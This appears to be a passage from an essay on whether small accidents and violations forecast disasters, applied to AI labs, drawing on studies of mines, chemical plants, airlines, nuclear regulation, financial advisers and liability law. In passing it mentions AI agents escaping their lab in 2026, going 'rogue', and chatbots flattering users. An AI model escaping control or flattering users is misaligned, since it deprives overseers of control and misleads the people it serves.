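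The study found only weak evidence for a connection, but that is not strong evidence that none exists. With only 53 facilities in the more serious group, even a simple comparison of averages could easily miss a true difference of one injury per 100 workers, nearly a third of the average rate. The hazard score also measures what a plant stores, not how difficult its processes are to run. The study does rule out a connection so strong that an insurer or a regulator could judge a plant's risk of explosion by its injury rate.

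Elliott and colleagues suggest a reason why management might be good at preventing injuries but bad at preventing explosions. Reducing injuries soon lowers what a company pays in workers' compensation, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and distant. A company that cared only about money could therefore reduce injuries while neglecting its pipes.

### Mines, where a connection appears

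The best evidence on the other side comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and asked whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Deaths were rare, with 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, spread over 574 mines.

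The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that an extra accident makes no difference to the odds of a death in the following year, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles them. The table gives the ratio for each kind of accident, first on its own and then after adjusting for the other kinds and for the hours worked at the mine.

| Accident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours and other accidents |
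|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that led to lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Mine size explained most of the apparent effect. A mine with a thousand workers will have more sprained backs and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if both are equally safe. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for this, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Each disabling injury still raised the odds of a death by 37%, and each reportable event without injury raised them by 2%, so it would take about 35 such events to double the odds.

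Counting the working days lost to injury gave a clearer result, though only severe everyday harm predicted deaths. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none, or 2.7 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost between 17 and 100 days had 1.75 times the odds after the same adjustment, and those that lost 16 or fewer did not differ from mines that lost none.

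Yorio and Moore also compared rates per hour worked, which removes much of the effect of mine size. In the year before a death, mines had about twice the usual rate of injuries that led to missed workdays (3.62 against 1.70 per 200,000 hours) and nearly seven times the usual rate of reportable events without injury (1.21 against 0.18).

Those events included roof falls, fires, floods and failures of hoisting equipment, which the law requires mines to report even if nobody is hurt. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) broke down the same data by cause. Roof falls made up 73% of the events without injury, and hoisting problems another 14%. Roof falls and dust explosions together caused about 18% of deaths. By contrast, more than half of the injuries that led to no lost working days came from handling materials or using hand tools, and neither was among the ten leading causes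 of death. Roof falls that hurt nobody are precursors to fatal accidents in a way that most hand-tool cuts are not.

Disabling injuries are harder to explain in this way, because 46% of them came from handling materials and they still predicted deaths. Poor management might have caused both the injuries and the deaths, but so might the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines extracted sand and gravel and a fifth extracted coal, and the models did not separate them. If coal mines have more disabling injuries and more deaths because coal mining is dangerous, the two will be correlated even when every mine is equally well run. Elliott and colleagues found that hazard could hide a connection between small and large accidents, but in the mines it could have created or exaggerated one.

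The study predicted only whether a mine had any deaths, so a mine where a vehicle ran over one worker counted the same as Upper Big Branch, where 29 people died in 2010. Vehicles and other haulage equipment caused 29% of all deaths, and machinery caused another 19%. Most of these are personal-safety accidents. The study therefore provides some evidence that severe injuries predict individual deaths, but very little evidence about disasters.

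### Airlines and their customers

Injuries and explosions are both accidents, but critics of AI labs often reason from evidence less closely related to disasters, such as how a company treats its users. The closest equivalent in older industries is a traveller's question about whether an airline that loses luggage also neglects its engines.

Dawna Rhoades and Blaise Waguespack studied this question several times and got different answers for different airlines. In *Better safe than service* (1999), they found a significant relationship between service and safety at the major American carriers in only one year, and called service a poor indicator of safety. In *Judging a book by it's cover* (2000), they ranked 20 smaller national and regional carriers on service and on safety for each year from 1991 to 1997. The two rankings were significantly correlated in four of the seven years, and they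 concluded that service was an "excellent indicator" of safety for this group.

That conclusion is too strong, since there was no significant correlation in the other three years. But the result is not negligible, because with 20 airlines a correlation between two rankings has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, which is larger than the 0.30 in the earlier illustration for AI labs. Small carriers may vary more than large ones in how well they are funded and managed, and poor funding or management could harm both service and safety.

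Rhoades and Waguespack (2004), in *Service and safety quality in US airlines*, found some evidence for such a common cause. Both service and safety improved as spending on maintenance rose. A poorly maintained aircraft may both delay and endanger its passengers, so late departures could be some evidence about safety. Rude staff or a strict refund policy would be much weaker evidence.

Budget airlines show that a company can give poor everyday service without having a worse safety record. *Strategic imperatives and the pursuit of quality in the US airline industry* (Rhoades and Waguespack, 2005) compared low-cost and traditional carriers from 1996 to 2004. Passengers complained significantly more about the low-cost carriers, but the two groups' safety rates did not differ significantly. An airline can choose to sell cheap, unpleasant flights and still keep them safe, particularly when passengers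 accept discomfort and regulators enforce maintenance standards.

The 2005 study measured safety by adding together accidents, lesser incidents, near mid-air collisions and pilot deviations, then dividing the total by departures. Fatal crashes alone are too rare to rank airlines by. The airline studies therefore show at most that poor service sometimes accompanies more frequent small safety failures. They do not show whether those failures predict a crash.

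### How much of an injury rate is luck

Small accidents may fail to predict large ones because the two have different causes, and also because the count of small accidents is mostly noise. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the most widely used measure of workplace safety in the United States. TRIR is the number of injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

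Suppose that a company's true rate is one injury per 200,000 hours worked and that its safety doesn't change. Over the next 200,000 hours, it has a 37% chance of recording no injuries, a 37% chance of recording one and a 26% chance of recording two or more. Managers who see the number fall from one to zero may reward themselves for a drop that happened by chance.

Chance affects larger companies' injury rates less, but the rates can still be too imprecise to compare. Hallowell and colleagues imagine one firm with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and another with 24 in 6 million. The second firm looks almost twice as safe, with 0.8 injuries per 200,000 hours against the first firm's 1.4. But the first firm's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.95, and the second's from 0.54 to 1.19, so the records do not show which is safer. A firm would need about 300 million hours of work to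 state a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place.

They also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. Changes in the injury rate were 96 to 98% random, and a company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no association between injury rates and deaths. The study's total of 3.26 trillion hours of work cannot be right, because it would mean that the ten companies together employed more than 100 million full-time workers every year. The calculations about chance do not depend on that total, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the results from the companies' records.

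Hallowell and colleagues conclude that minor injuries and deaths have different causes. They may be right, but their finding that injury rates are mostly random weakens the argument, because rates this noisy would fail to predict deaths even if the causes were the same. If only about 3% of the variation in injury rates reflects real differences in safety, then even a perfect relationship between those differences and the risk of death would produce an observed correlation of about 0.17.

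Luck is a less convincing explanation for the weak result at the chemical plants. The average facility in that study had 404 workers and, at the average injury rate, would record about 14 injuries a year, enough to separate many good records from bad ones. More likely, the injuries and the chemical accidents mostly had different causes.

### A reactor with a good rating

A good reputation can mislead regulators, just as a low injury rate can. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shut down for inspection and refuelling in February 2002. The following month its operator, FirstEnergy, discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack.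 If it had burst and the emergency systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for missing the damage. The NRC had consistently assessed FirstEnergy as a "good performer" while the corrosion was probably spreading. Because of this rating, the NRC carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions, and its staff assumed that the company would fix any problems it found. According to Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins.

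The signs of corrosion had been visible for years. Before 1998 the reactor's cooling system lost about 0.06 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the system was still losing between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. Staff had rarely cleaned the building's air coolers, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they had to remove boric acid from the coolers 28 times. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the monitors' filters collected rust. In 2000 FirstEnergy had photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor's lid.

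Each of these signs seemed minor. The leak stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, so inspectors did not pursue it. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance. GAO found that the inspectors did not know what acid and rust in those places could mean. One said he would not have thought the condition significant even if he had seen the photographs. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

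At Davis-Besse, then, small events did forecast a large one, but the regulator watched the wrong summary of them. Its general rating averaged the plant's performance over many activities, most of which had nothing to do with the lid. The leak, the acid and the rust were all effects of the process that was destroying the lid. The NRC later trained inspectors to recognise such signs, but GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) still found the agency weak at spotting early decline. GAO also found that plants with worse overall ratings tended to have problems with human performance and with finding and correcting faults. This suggests that some common causes do matter, but we need separate evidence to tell whether rule violations forecast serious trouble at nuclear plants.

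### What the chemical industry decided to count

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard for measuring process safety. The institute published its Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, the same month Deepwater Horizon exploded. The standard uses its own triangle rather than the injury rate, and every tier concerns the escape of dangerous material or the safeguards against it. The third column uses Texas City to illustrate the kind of event in each tier.

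| Tier | What a company counts | Illustration from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as deaths, evacuations or large fires, or above a high quantity | The explosion of March 2005 |
| 2 | Smaller releases with lesser consequences | A limited escape of vapour from the drum |
| 3 | Events that challenge a safety system, such as a process exceeding its safe limits | A tower that fills too high during a start-up but does not overflow |
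| 4 | Weaknesses in discipline and management, such as overdue inspections or training | A legally required study of the relief system that was 13 years overdue |

Companies can publish and compare their numbers for the first two tiers. The lower tiers differ too much from plant to plant for that, so under the standard they are mainly for managers on the site. Hopkins explains that the middle of such a triangle is useful because its events are frequent enough to show whether safety is getting better or worse. A refinery may go decades without a catastrophe, which makes its catastrophe rate useless as a measure, but Texas City had several hundred releases in a single year.

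Precursors help forecast major accidents because a major accident usually requires both a precursor and the failure of the remaining safeguards. The expected frequency of the accident is therefore the frequency of the precursor multiplied by the probability that those safeguards fail. Suppose a drum releases flammable vapour twice a year, and one release in 200 ignites and kills people. A fatal explosion should then occur about once in 100 years. If the company halves the releases and changes nothing else, it should occur about once in 200 years. Halving the number of sprained ankles would not change the expected frequency of explosions.

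The same calculation shows a weakness of counting precursors, which is that the count doesn't measure the safeguards that come after them. Suppose that the company moves occupied trailers next to the drum, as BP did, and one release in 40 now becomes fatal. A fatal explosion should then occur once in 20 years, although the number of releases hasn't changed. The count can also mislead people when a series of releases hurts no one and they conclude that releases are safe.

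For that reason, companies also have to test the safeguards themselves. Hopkins distinguishes between measuring whether a company tests its alarms on time, how many alarms fail in the tests, and how many fail in use. A plant could complete every test on schedule and find that half its alarms don't work, so it could be in serious danger despite a perfect score for on-time testing. It's also possible for a plant to fall behind on its tests while all its alarms work.

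Some warnings are too unusual to track as a rate but still call for an investigation. Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, had an excellent record on lost-time injuries before it exploded in 1998. Part of the plant had become abnormally cold before the explosion, and Esso failed to treat this as a warning. Hopkins cites research showing that virtually every major accident follows warning signs. That is almost bound to be true in hindsight, and it does not mean that most warning signs lead to accidents. To estimate how much a warning raises the risk, we would also need to know how often similar plants had the same warning without an accident.

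Small accidents predict large ones when both begin in the same way and the large one is worse only because further safeguards fail. There must also be enough small accidents to outweigh luck, and the operations compared must be similar in size and hazard. When small and large accidents share only their management, the evidence for a connection is much weaker. There is almost no evidence that injuries predict chemical accidents, and the evidence linking an airline's service to its safety varies with the type of airline. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles a release of vapour, because an AI system that did far greater damage might begin by escaping in the same way. A chatbot that flatters its users is more like a slip on the stairs, unless the test that would have caught the flattery is also missing from the lab's work on dangerous models.

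## Do small violations forecast serious misconduct?

Violations might reveal more than accidents do about a company's values and honesty, because a careful company can have an accident through bad luck, but cheating a customer or hiding a fault is a decision. Research on misconduct partly supports this, though most of it is about whether people who break a rule once will break a similar rule again. Critics of AI labs are making a harder prediction, from small offences to very large ones.

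### Violations at nuclear plants

Violations are routine at American nuclear plants, and not all are deliberate. GAO reported that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors found 12,170 between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, or about 2,000 a year. Serious events are far rarer. The NRC must tell Congress about every "abnormal occurrence", an unscheduled event that it considers significant for public health or safety. It reported five between July and September 1989, only one of them at a power plant.

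Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than 1,000 inspections to study how safety violations are related to abnormal occurrences. A plant's record depends on its inspector as well as on its actual violations. If one inspector finds 40% of the 20 violations at one plant, and another finds 90% of the 10 at a second plant, the first plant will have eight on record and the second will have nine, so the worse plant will look slightly better. Feinstein's models account for missed violations, differences between inspectors, and violations that last from one inspection to the next. This allowed Feinstein to compare abnormal occurrences with undetected violations as well as recorded ones.

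Few studies of misconduct compare minor breaches with more serious events in this way. But an abnormal occurrence is far less serious than a meltdown, so even a close relationship between breaches and abnormal occurrences might not extend to meltdowns. The two measures can also overlap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1989), for example, classed serious deficiencies in management controls at the Surry plant in Virginia as an abnormal occurrence. In a case like that, the violations and the "serious event" may be two descriptions of the same bad management.

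### Financial advisers who offend again

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) is the largest study of repeated misconduct. It covers every financial adviser registered with the American industry's regulator from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. Its definition of misconduct includes customer settlements, regulatory penalties and leaving a firm after allegations. In any one year, 0.60% of advisers committed misconduct by this definition.

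Of the financial advisers with any misconduct on their record, 27% had at least two cases. If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, the figure would be about 2%. About 1% of American doctors face a malpractice case each year, similar to the yearly rate of misconduct among advisers, but more than half of doctors face one during their careers. Egan and colleagues infer that malpractice cases are largely a matter of chance, whereas misconduct by financial advisers is concentrated in a small group.

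They then compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit new misconduct, which made them about five times as likely as the average adviser. The difference shrinks over time. One year after a case, 11% of advisers had another. Five years after, about 4% did, and nine years after, 1.5% did, which is still more than twice the average. Some of the early repeats may be a single dispute that ran into a second calendar year, but that can't explain the difference after nine years.

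A clean record is much less informative than a past offense. About 7% of advisers have misconduct on their record. If they offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly 36% of new cases. By this rough calculation, an adviser with a clean record has a yearly risk of about 0.41%, compared with 0.60% for all advisers.

The study tests whether one offence predicts another, but not whether small offences predict large ones. The cases vary widely in size, with a median settlement of $40,000 and an average of about $550,000, but the main test counts them all equally. Egan and colleagues got similar results when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud. This shows that serious offenders reoffend, but it doesn't show whether people who commit minor offences go on to commit serious ones.

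Misconduct rates also differ persistently between firms. The share of advisers with a misconduct record ranges from one in 36 at one large firm to more than one in seven at some others. When the share of a firm's advisers who committed misconduct was one percentage point higher in one year, it was on average 0.33 points higher in the next. Misconduct was also about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record.

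Recruitment is part of the explanation. Almost half of the advisers who commit misconduct leave their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who leave find another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employs many people with misconduct records. A firm may therefore keep a bad record because it attracts and tolerates people who behave badly, even if it doesn't teach anyone to cheat.

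### From private conduct to professional conduct

Critics of AI labs often use one kind of behaviour to predict another, so a closer test of their reasoning is whether misconduct in one part of life predicts misconduct in another. For *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) hired private investigators to search for chief executives' legal records. They compared 109 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued for accounting fraud with 109 similar companies that it had not.

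Before the fraud began, 20% of chief executives at the fraudulent companies had a legal record, compared with 4.5% at other companies. The offences ranged from speeding to domestic violence. In the matched sample, a company whose chief executive had a record was 2.2 times as likely to commit fraud in the following year, and the SEC was about 7.5 times as likely to name that executive as a perpetrator.

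Some of these offences were serious. Twelve chief executives at the fraudulent companies had committed offences such as drunk driving or drug felonies, and none at the other companies had. However, the results were similar when Davidson and colleagues counted only speeding tickets. Dey (2022) also reports that companies whose chief executives have even minor traffic tickets are more prone to fraud and insider trading.

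The two groups of companies might have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. To check, they compared the chief executive with the chief financial officer at each of 75 fraudulent companies. An executive with a legal record was 42% more likely to be named in the fraud than one without. Since both executives worked at the same company, its industry and finances can't explain this difference.

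This is the best evidence here that minor violations can forecast serious misconduct, but a speeding ticket is still not cause for alarm. The researchers chose a sample in which half of the companies were fraudulent. Suppose that in the real world one company in 100 is committing fraud, and that its chief executive is about 4.4 times (20/4.5) as likely as other chief executives to have a legal record. A record would then raise the probability of fraud from 1% to about 4%. Davidson and colleagues also warn that their samples are small, that they could study only frauds the SEC had detected, and that certain executives may be drawn to certain companies.

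A chief executive's record of law-breaking predicted that person's own dishonesty, but not fraud by other insiders or honest mistakes in the accounts. Of the companies that had to correct such mistakes, 8% had a chief executive with a record, compared with 7% of the companies that did not. Owning luxury cars, boats or houses was a better sign of loose controls. Companies run by chief executives who owned none were about 41% less likely to make a serious accounting error. A lawful habit was therefore a better predictor than law-breaking of the kind of carelessness that might let a dangerous AI model escape.

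In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) studied private behaviour that is legal but involves deceit. In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people who want affairs. The researchers searched these records for people accused of professional misconduct and for similar people who had not been accused. The table shows the percentage of each group who had paid to use the site.

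| People accused of misconduct | Number | Paid users | Paid users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with financial advisers | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with senior executives | 569 | 4.0% | 1.8% |

In the fourth setting, Griffin and colleagues counted a shareholder lawsuit or a misstatement in the accounts as misconduct at public companies. In a typical year, 5.6% of companies had either. The probability was about twice as high at companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had paid to use the site, although only 47 chief executives and 48 chief financial officers had done so.

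Griffin and colleagues conclude that personal and professional conduct are closely related. The ratios are consistent, but they do not make infidelity a useful test for misconduct. More than 97% of the police officers with serious or repeated complaints had not paid to use the site. A sign this rare can double the odds of misconduct and still be absent in most people who commit it. Across the two groups of officers, the correlation between using the site and misconduct works out to only about 0.06. Many people in the comparison groups had probably been unfaithful without using the site, which would make the true relationship harder to see.

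The study also offers some evidence about severity. Officers with the most serious complaints against them, such as bribery, criminal misconduct and the use of force, were the most likely to have used the site. However, earlier behaviour predicts misconduct better when the two are more alike. Among financial advisers, infidelity roughly doubled the odds of misconduct, whereas Egan and colleagues found that earlier professional misconduct made it about five times as likely.

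### Banks in two crises

The clearest evidence of persistence in whole organisations concerns losses rather than rule-breaking. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) studied 347 American banks that went through both the financial crisis that followed Russia's debt default in August 1998 and the much worse one that began in 2007.

In general, the banks that did worst in the 1998 crisis did worst again in 2007 and 2008. Lehman Brothers collapsed six months after Richard Fuld, who ran it in both crises, said in 2008, "We learned a ton in '98". For every 1% of its share value that a bank lost in the first crisis, it lost a further 0.66% a year between July 2007 and December 2008. Overall, 7.5% of the banks failed, but a bank whose 1998 return was 12.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower was about five percentage points more likely to fail.

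The effect did not depend on whether the same chief executive was in charge. Banks that did badly in both crises had grown faster beforehand, borrowed more, and relied more on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. These features explained only part of the persistence, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues suspect that other aspects of a bank's business model or culture explain the rest. The relationship held for larger banks but not smaller ones.

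A bank's share returns during a calm period in 1997 did not predict its losses in the later crisis, and its losses in 1998 did not predict its returns in the calm years of 2005 and 2006. Losses in the 1998 crisis predicted losses in the later one because both crises strained the same weaknesses.

The study compares banks' performance in one crisis with their performance in another, so it is a reason for caution about judging an organisation in quiet times. It is weaker evidence about misconduct, because a bank can take large risks without breaking any rule, and its shareholders may even have wanted it to. The calm-period test also doesn't show that everyday caution is irrelevant, because a bank with high share returns in 1997 was not necessarily careful. For AI labs, the nearest equivalent to the losses of 1998 would be a frightening incident that the lab survived, and the study gives some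 reason to doubt that surviving one changes an organisation.

### How far honesty carries over

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about whether honesty is a general trait. In a study published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation correlated at only about 0.20 with the same child's honesty in another, so a child who copied answers in class might still be honest with money.

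Some philosophers have taken results like this to mean that broad virtues are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, Gilbert Harman and John Doris accept that people have "local" traits, which show up consistently within a narrow kind of situation. They doubt only that most people are honest or dishonest across very different situations. The financial advisers fit this view well, since the same advisers repeated the same kind of offence in the same job.

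The main reply, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein developed in 1979, is that one act is a poor measure of a person. Any single act depends on mood, temptation and luck, but these influences tend to cancel out over many acts. If every pair of acts has a correlation *r*, the average of *n* acts has the following correlation with the average of *n* other acts:

correlation = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

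If the correlation between single acts (*r*) is 0.20, the correlation between two averages of ten acts each is 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.71. So a weak relationship between single acts is compatible with a strong general trait.

Averaging many past acts is less helpful for predicting a catastrophe, which may follow from a single decision. It reduces the noise in the past record but not in the one future act. If any two single acts have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between an average of *n* acts and one new act is *r* × √*n* ÷ √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), which never exceeds the square root of *r*.

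| Past acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many future acts | Correlation with one future act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

So even an endless record of small acts would account for only 20% of the variation in a single new one. This calculation assumes that the new act is the same kind as the old ones. If a decision about a dangerous model correlates at less than 0.20 with each everyday decision, because other people make it or far more money is at stake, the record would account for less than 20% of the variation in that decision.

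### Small offences that grow

So far, small and large offences have gone together because of a lasting trait or business model. A small offence might also cause a larger one. It would then be a precursor in the full sense, and stopping it early would prevent the larger one.

Welsh and colleagues tested this in 2015 in four experiments that ran over several rounds. People whose opportunities to cheat grew step by step were more likely to cheat on a larger scale than people who met the large opportunity suddenly. The researchers favour the explanation that people excuse each small step, which makes the next one easier to excuse. The experiments show that this can happen within a short session and for modest rewards, but they don't measure how often it happens in companies.

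Accounting fraud can develop in a similar way. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman, who found that overconfident chief executives are more likely to begin by overstating profits slightly, within the rules. If the profits they expected do not arrive, they have to overstate more the next time to hide the gap, whether or not their conscience has weakened.

*Boiling the Frog Slowly* (2018) sorts executives' accounts of how they became involved in fraud into five groups. Some executives wanted to stay consistent with what they had done before, which is close to gradual escalation. Others followed colleagues' requests or felt loyal to a core group, and some drifted into fraud while trying to repair a chaotic accounting system. The executives gave these explanations afterward, and people who have committed fraud may prefer to remember getting into it gradually.

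When police officers abuse their position for sexual purposes, the abuse can start with behaviour that seems harmless, such as a message from a personal phone or kisses at the end of a text, according to *Learning the lessons issue 40* from the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales. As with warning signs before industrial accidents, these cases all ended badly, so they cannot show how many officers sent a friendly message and went no further.

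Some psychologists have proposed the opposite effect, moral licensing, in which doing good makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards. A lab proud of its work against bioweapons might then feel entitled to neglect everyday harms from its chatbots, and the correlation between how labs handle catastrophic risks and everyday harms could be negative. The evidence for moral licensing is shaky. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found in 2009 that people who had written about their own good qualities gave less to charity. Blanken and colleagues repeated the experiment three times in 2014, once with 940 people, and did not find the effect.

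Researchers have not settled whether escalation or stable traits matter more. *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime*, a systematic review, found that failures of moral self-regulation, such as finding excuses, were the main mechanism in 30.8% of studies and stable traits in another 30.8%. Those figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so they provide little evidence of how much crime each mechanism causes.

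### From people to companies

Choices seem to repeat more reliably than minor accidents, which makes violations the better measure of character. Misconduct among financial advisers was still detectable nine years later, while changes in injury rates at construction companies were almost entirely random. An adviser with a record is also five times as likely as the average adviser to offend. Ordinary injuries in a mine did not predict deaths once researchers allowed for the mine's size, but this isn't directly comparable with the adviser finding, which relates misconduct to more misconduct. None of these studies measured a disaster, so they don't show how well violations forecast one.

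Much of this advantage may disappear when the subject is a company. An adviser who cheats a client usually decides alone, but a decision to release a dangerous model may pass through researchers, lawyers, executives and a board, any of whom could stop it. One leader's private behaviour is weak evidence of how all of them will act. In the study of infidelity, use of the website by executives below the top two posts was unrelated to corporate misconduct, and the overall rate of use at a financial firm did not predict misconduct by its advisers.

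Bad habits can also persist in companies for reasons that don't apply to individuals. The banks kept their weaknesses after their chief executives left, and advisory firms kept theirs partly by hiring people whom other firms had dismissed. To judge whether a lab's bad habit will last, an outsider should therefore look at how the lab earns its money and whom it promotes, as well as at the person in charge. Replacing a dishonest leader may make little difference if the incentives stay the same, though in the fraud study it was the leader's own record that mattered.

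An AI lab's broken promise to publish safety tests resembles an adviser's earlier misconduct more than it resembles a speeding ticket, because the same executives may later decide whether to disclose a graver danger. The broken promise could therefore be fairly strong evidence of how they would act. But Egan and colleagues needed eleven years of data on more than a million advisers to measure how much a record matters. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and outsiders know only about the broken promises that somebody noticed.

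## Do organisations take more care when more is at stake?

A lab's past conduct is a good guide only if the lab keeps behaving in much the same way once its models become dangerous. Some people expect labs to become far more careful when millions of lives are at risk. Others expect them to become more reckless because more money and power will be at stake.

There are several reasons to expect more care when more is at stake. A company that loses a lawsuit over a chatbot can usually afford the payout, but one that causes a national disaster could lose everything. A product team may decide alone how flattering a chatbot should be, but a decision about bioweapons will probably go to the chief executive and the board. Employees who put up with a careless launch may refuse to work on one that could kill thousands. Governments may also step in, as they did in 2026 with limits on AI releases. In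 October 2026 the White House ordered frontier labs to disclose immediately any incident in which their AI agents had gone rogue, which was the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a rule on them, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026).

But the model that could do the most harm may also be the most profitable, so every week of delay costs more. Rivals may be close behind. A lab that keeps a dangerous model secret to prevent theft also hides it from people who might object. And a disaster may do far more damage than the company could pay for.

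### More careful, but more dangerous

A simple model shows why a loss too big to pay for matters so much. Suppose that a firm spends *x* on precaution before it releases a product. With no precaution, the chance of an accident is 10%. Each $10 million of spending cuts the remaining chance by about 63%:

chance of an accident = 0.1 × exp(−*x*/*k*), where *k* = $10 million

If an accident would cost the firm *L*, the firm wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

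total cost = *x* + 0.1 × *L* × exp(−*x*/*k*)

It should keep spending until one more dollar of precaution saves only one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount to spend:

*x* = *k* × ln(0.1 × *L*/*k*)

The table applies this formula to three cases. In the first, an accident does $1 billion of harm and the firm pays for all of it. In the second, an accident does $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, but the firm can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. In the third, the firm hypothetically pays for the whole $10 trillion.

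| Harm to society | Loss to the firm | Spending on precaution | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $23 million | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $69 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $115 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million |

In the second case, the firm spends three times as much on precautions as in the first, and an accident is a hundred times less likely. Its staff could truthfully say that they had never been so careful. But an accident would do 10,000 times as much harm, so the expected harm is a hundred times greater. Spending another $46 million on precautions would reduce the expected harm by $990 million, but the firm has no financial reason to do so.

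The table also assumes that catastrophes cost no more to prevent than small accidents. If the same reduction in risk cost ten times as much (*k* = $100 million), the firm in the second case would spend about $460 million, and the expected harm would still rise to $10 billion. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a lab is getting safer, because the problem may be growing faster.

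*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Shavell's main example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. A firm with few enough assets takes no care at all, which happens in the model above when the firm has less than $100 million to lose.

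Shavell adds that such firms also take on too many risky projects. Suppose the product in the second case is worth $500 million, all of which goes to the firm. The firm releases it, because precaution and its own expected loss cost it only $79 million. Including the harm to everyone else, the cost is about $1.07 billion, more than twice the benefit. If the firm spent $115 million on precaution, the full cost would be only $125 million, and the product would be well worth releasing.

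### Why liability alone may not be enough

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. Many legal systems apply it to the owners of tigers, and Kahn reports that support for applying it to AI companies grew in the autumn of 2026. It could help with harms that a lab can afford to pay for. But the firm in the second case is already liable up to the full value of everything it owns, and its expected harm to society is still $1 billion.

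Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. But if a court set proper care at $115 million here, the firm would still prefer to spend $69 million and accept an expected loss of $10 million. It would meet the court's standard only if it had at least $3.7 trillion to lose.

A government could require the firm to insure against the full harm. This works well if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot do this, Shavell finds that the firm may take less care than before, because it is no longer risking its own money. For instance, a utility might stop paying for better operator training if the insurer could not judge the training. Full insurance may also be unavailable. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American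 nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap does not limit the damage itself.

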